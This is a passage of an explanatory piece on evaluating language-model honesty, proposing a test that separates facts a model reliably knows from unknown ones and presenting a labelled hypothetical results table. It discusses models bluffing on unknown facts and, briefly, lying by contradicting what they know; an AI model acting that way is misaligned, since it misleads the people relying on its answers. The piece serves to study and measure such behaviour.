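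The alignment assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a marked improvement in hallucination, alongside results on misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Putting it there is reasonable if the model has become better at admitting what it doesn't know, but if it has only learned more facts, the improvement belongs with its capabilities. OpenAI's results on LongFact and FActScore are ambiguous in the same way, because they count false claims in long answers without establishing what the models believed.

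### What a knowledge-base test of honesty should report

Researchers can use a knowledge base to test honesty if they first find out which facts the model can reliably recall. They could ask about each fact ten times in a neutral setting, with several wordings, and use only relations whose answers are hard to guess. A fact would count as known if the model answers correctly at least nine times, and as unknown if it does no better than chance even when given answer options. Facts in between, including many that the model has stored but can't reliably recall, should form a separate group.

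The researchers would then ask again under the conditions they care about, with a clear option to decline. Leaving out the middle group, an imaginary model might produce these results:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 570 | 10 | 20 | 600 |
| Unknown facts | 20 | 180 | 200 | 400 |

The usual measures give an error rate of 19% and a conditional hallucination rate of 46%. The table is much more informative because it shows that the model's problem is bluffing, with hardly any sign of lying. The model guessed on half of the unknown facts, including 20 correct guesses that the conditional rate leaves out. It contradicted what it knew on at most 1.7% of the known facts and declined to answer on another 3.3%.

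A published report should give these counts for each relation and popularity group, so that others can recompute the rates for a different mix of questions. It should also quote the exact instruction about declining to answer and state the penalty for errors. Running the test with two or three different stated penalties would show whether the model answers more selectively as the penalty rises. Grading should include a separate category for answers that the model marks as uncertain, since a guess labelled as a guess doesn't mislead anyone. Researchers should also check a sample of the answer keys, especially those for obscure entities.

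The ten wrong answers about known facts are few enough for a person to read, and each is worth examining. Any of them could be due to a shared name, unusual wording or a random slip. Those that have no such explanation and recur when researchers repeat the question are the best evidence of dishonesty this kind of test can provide.
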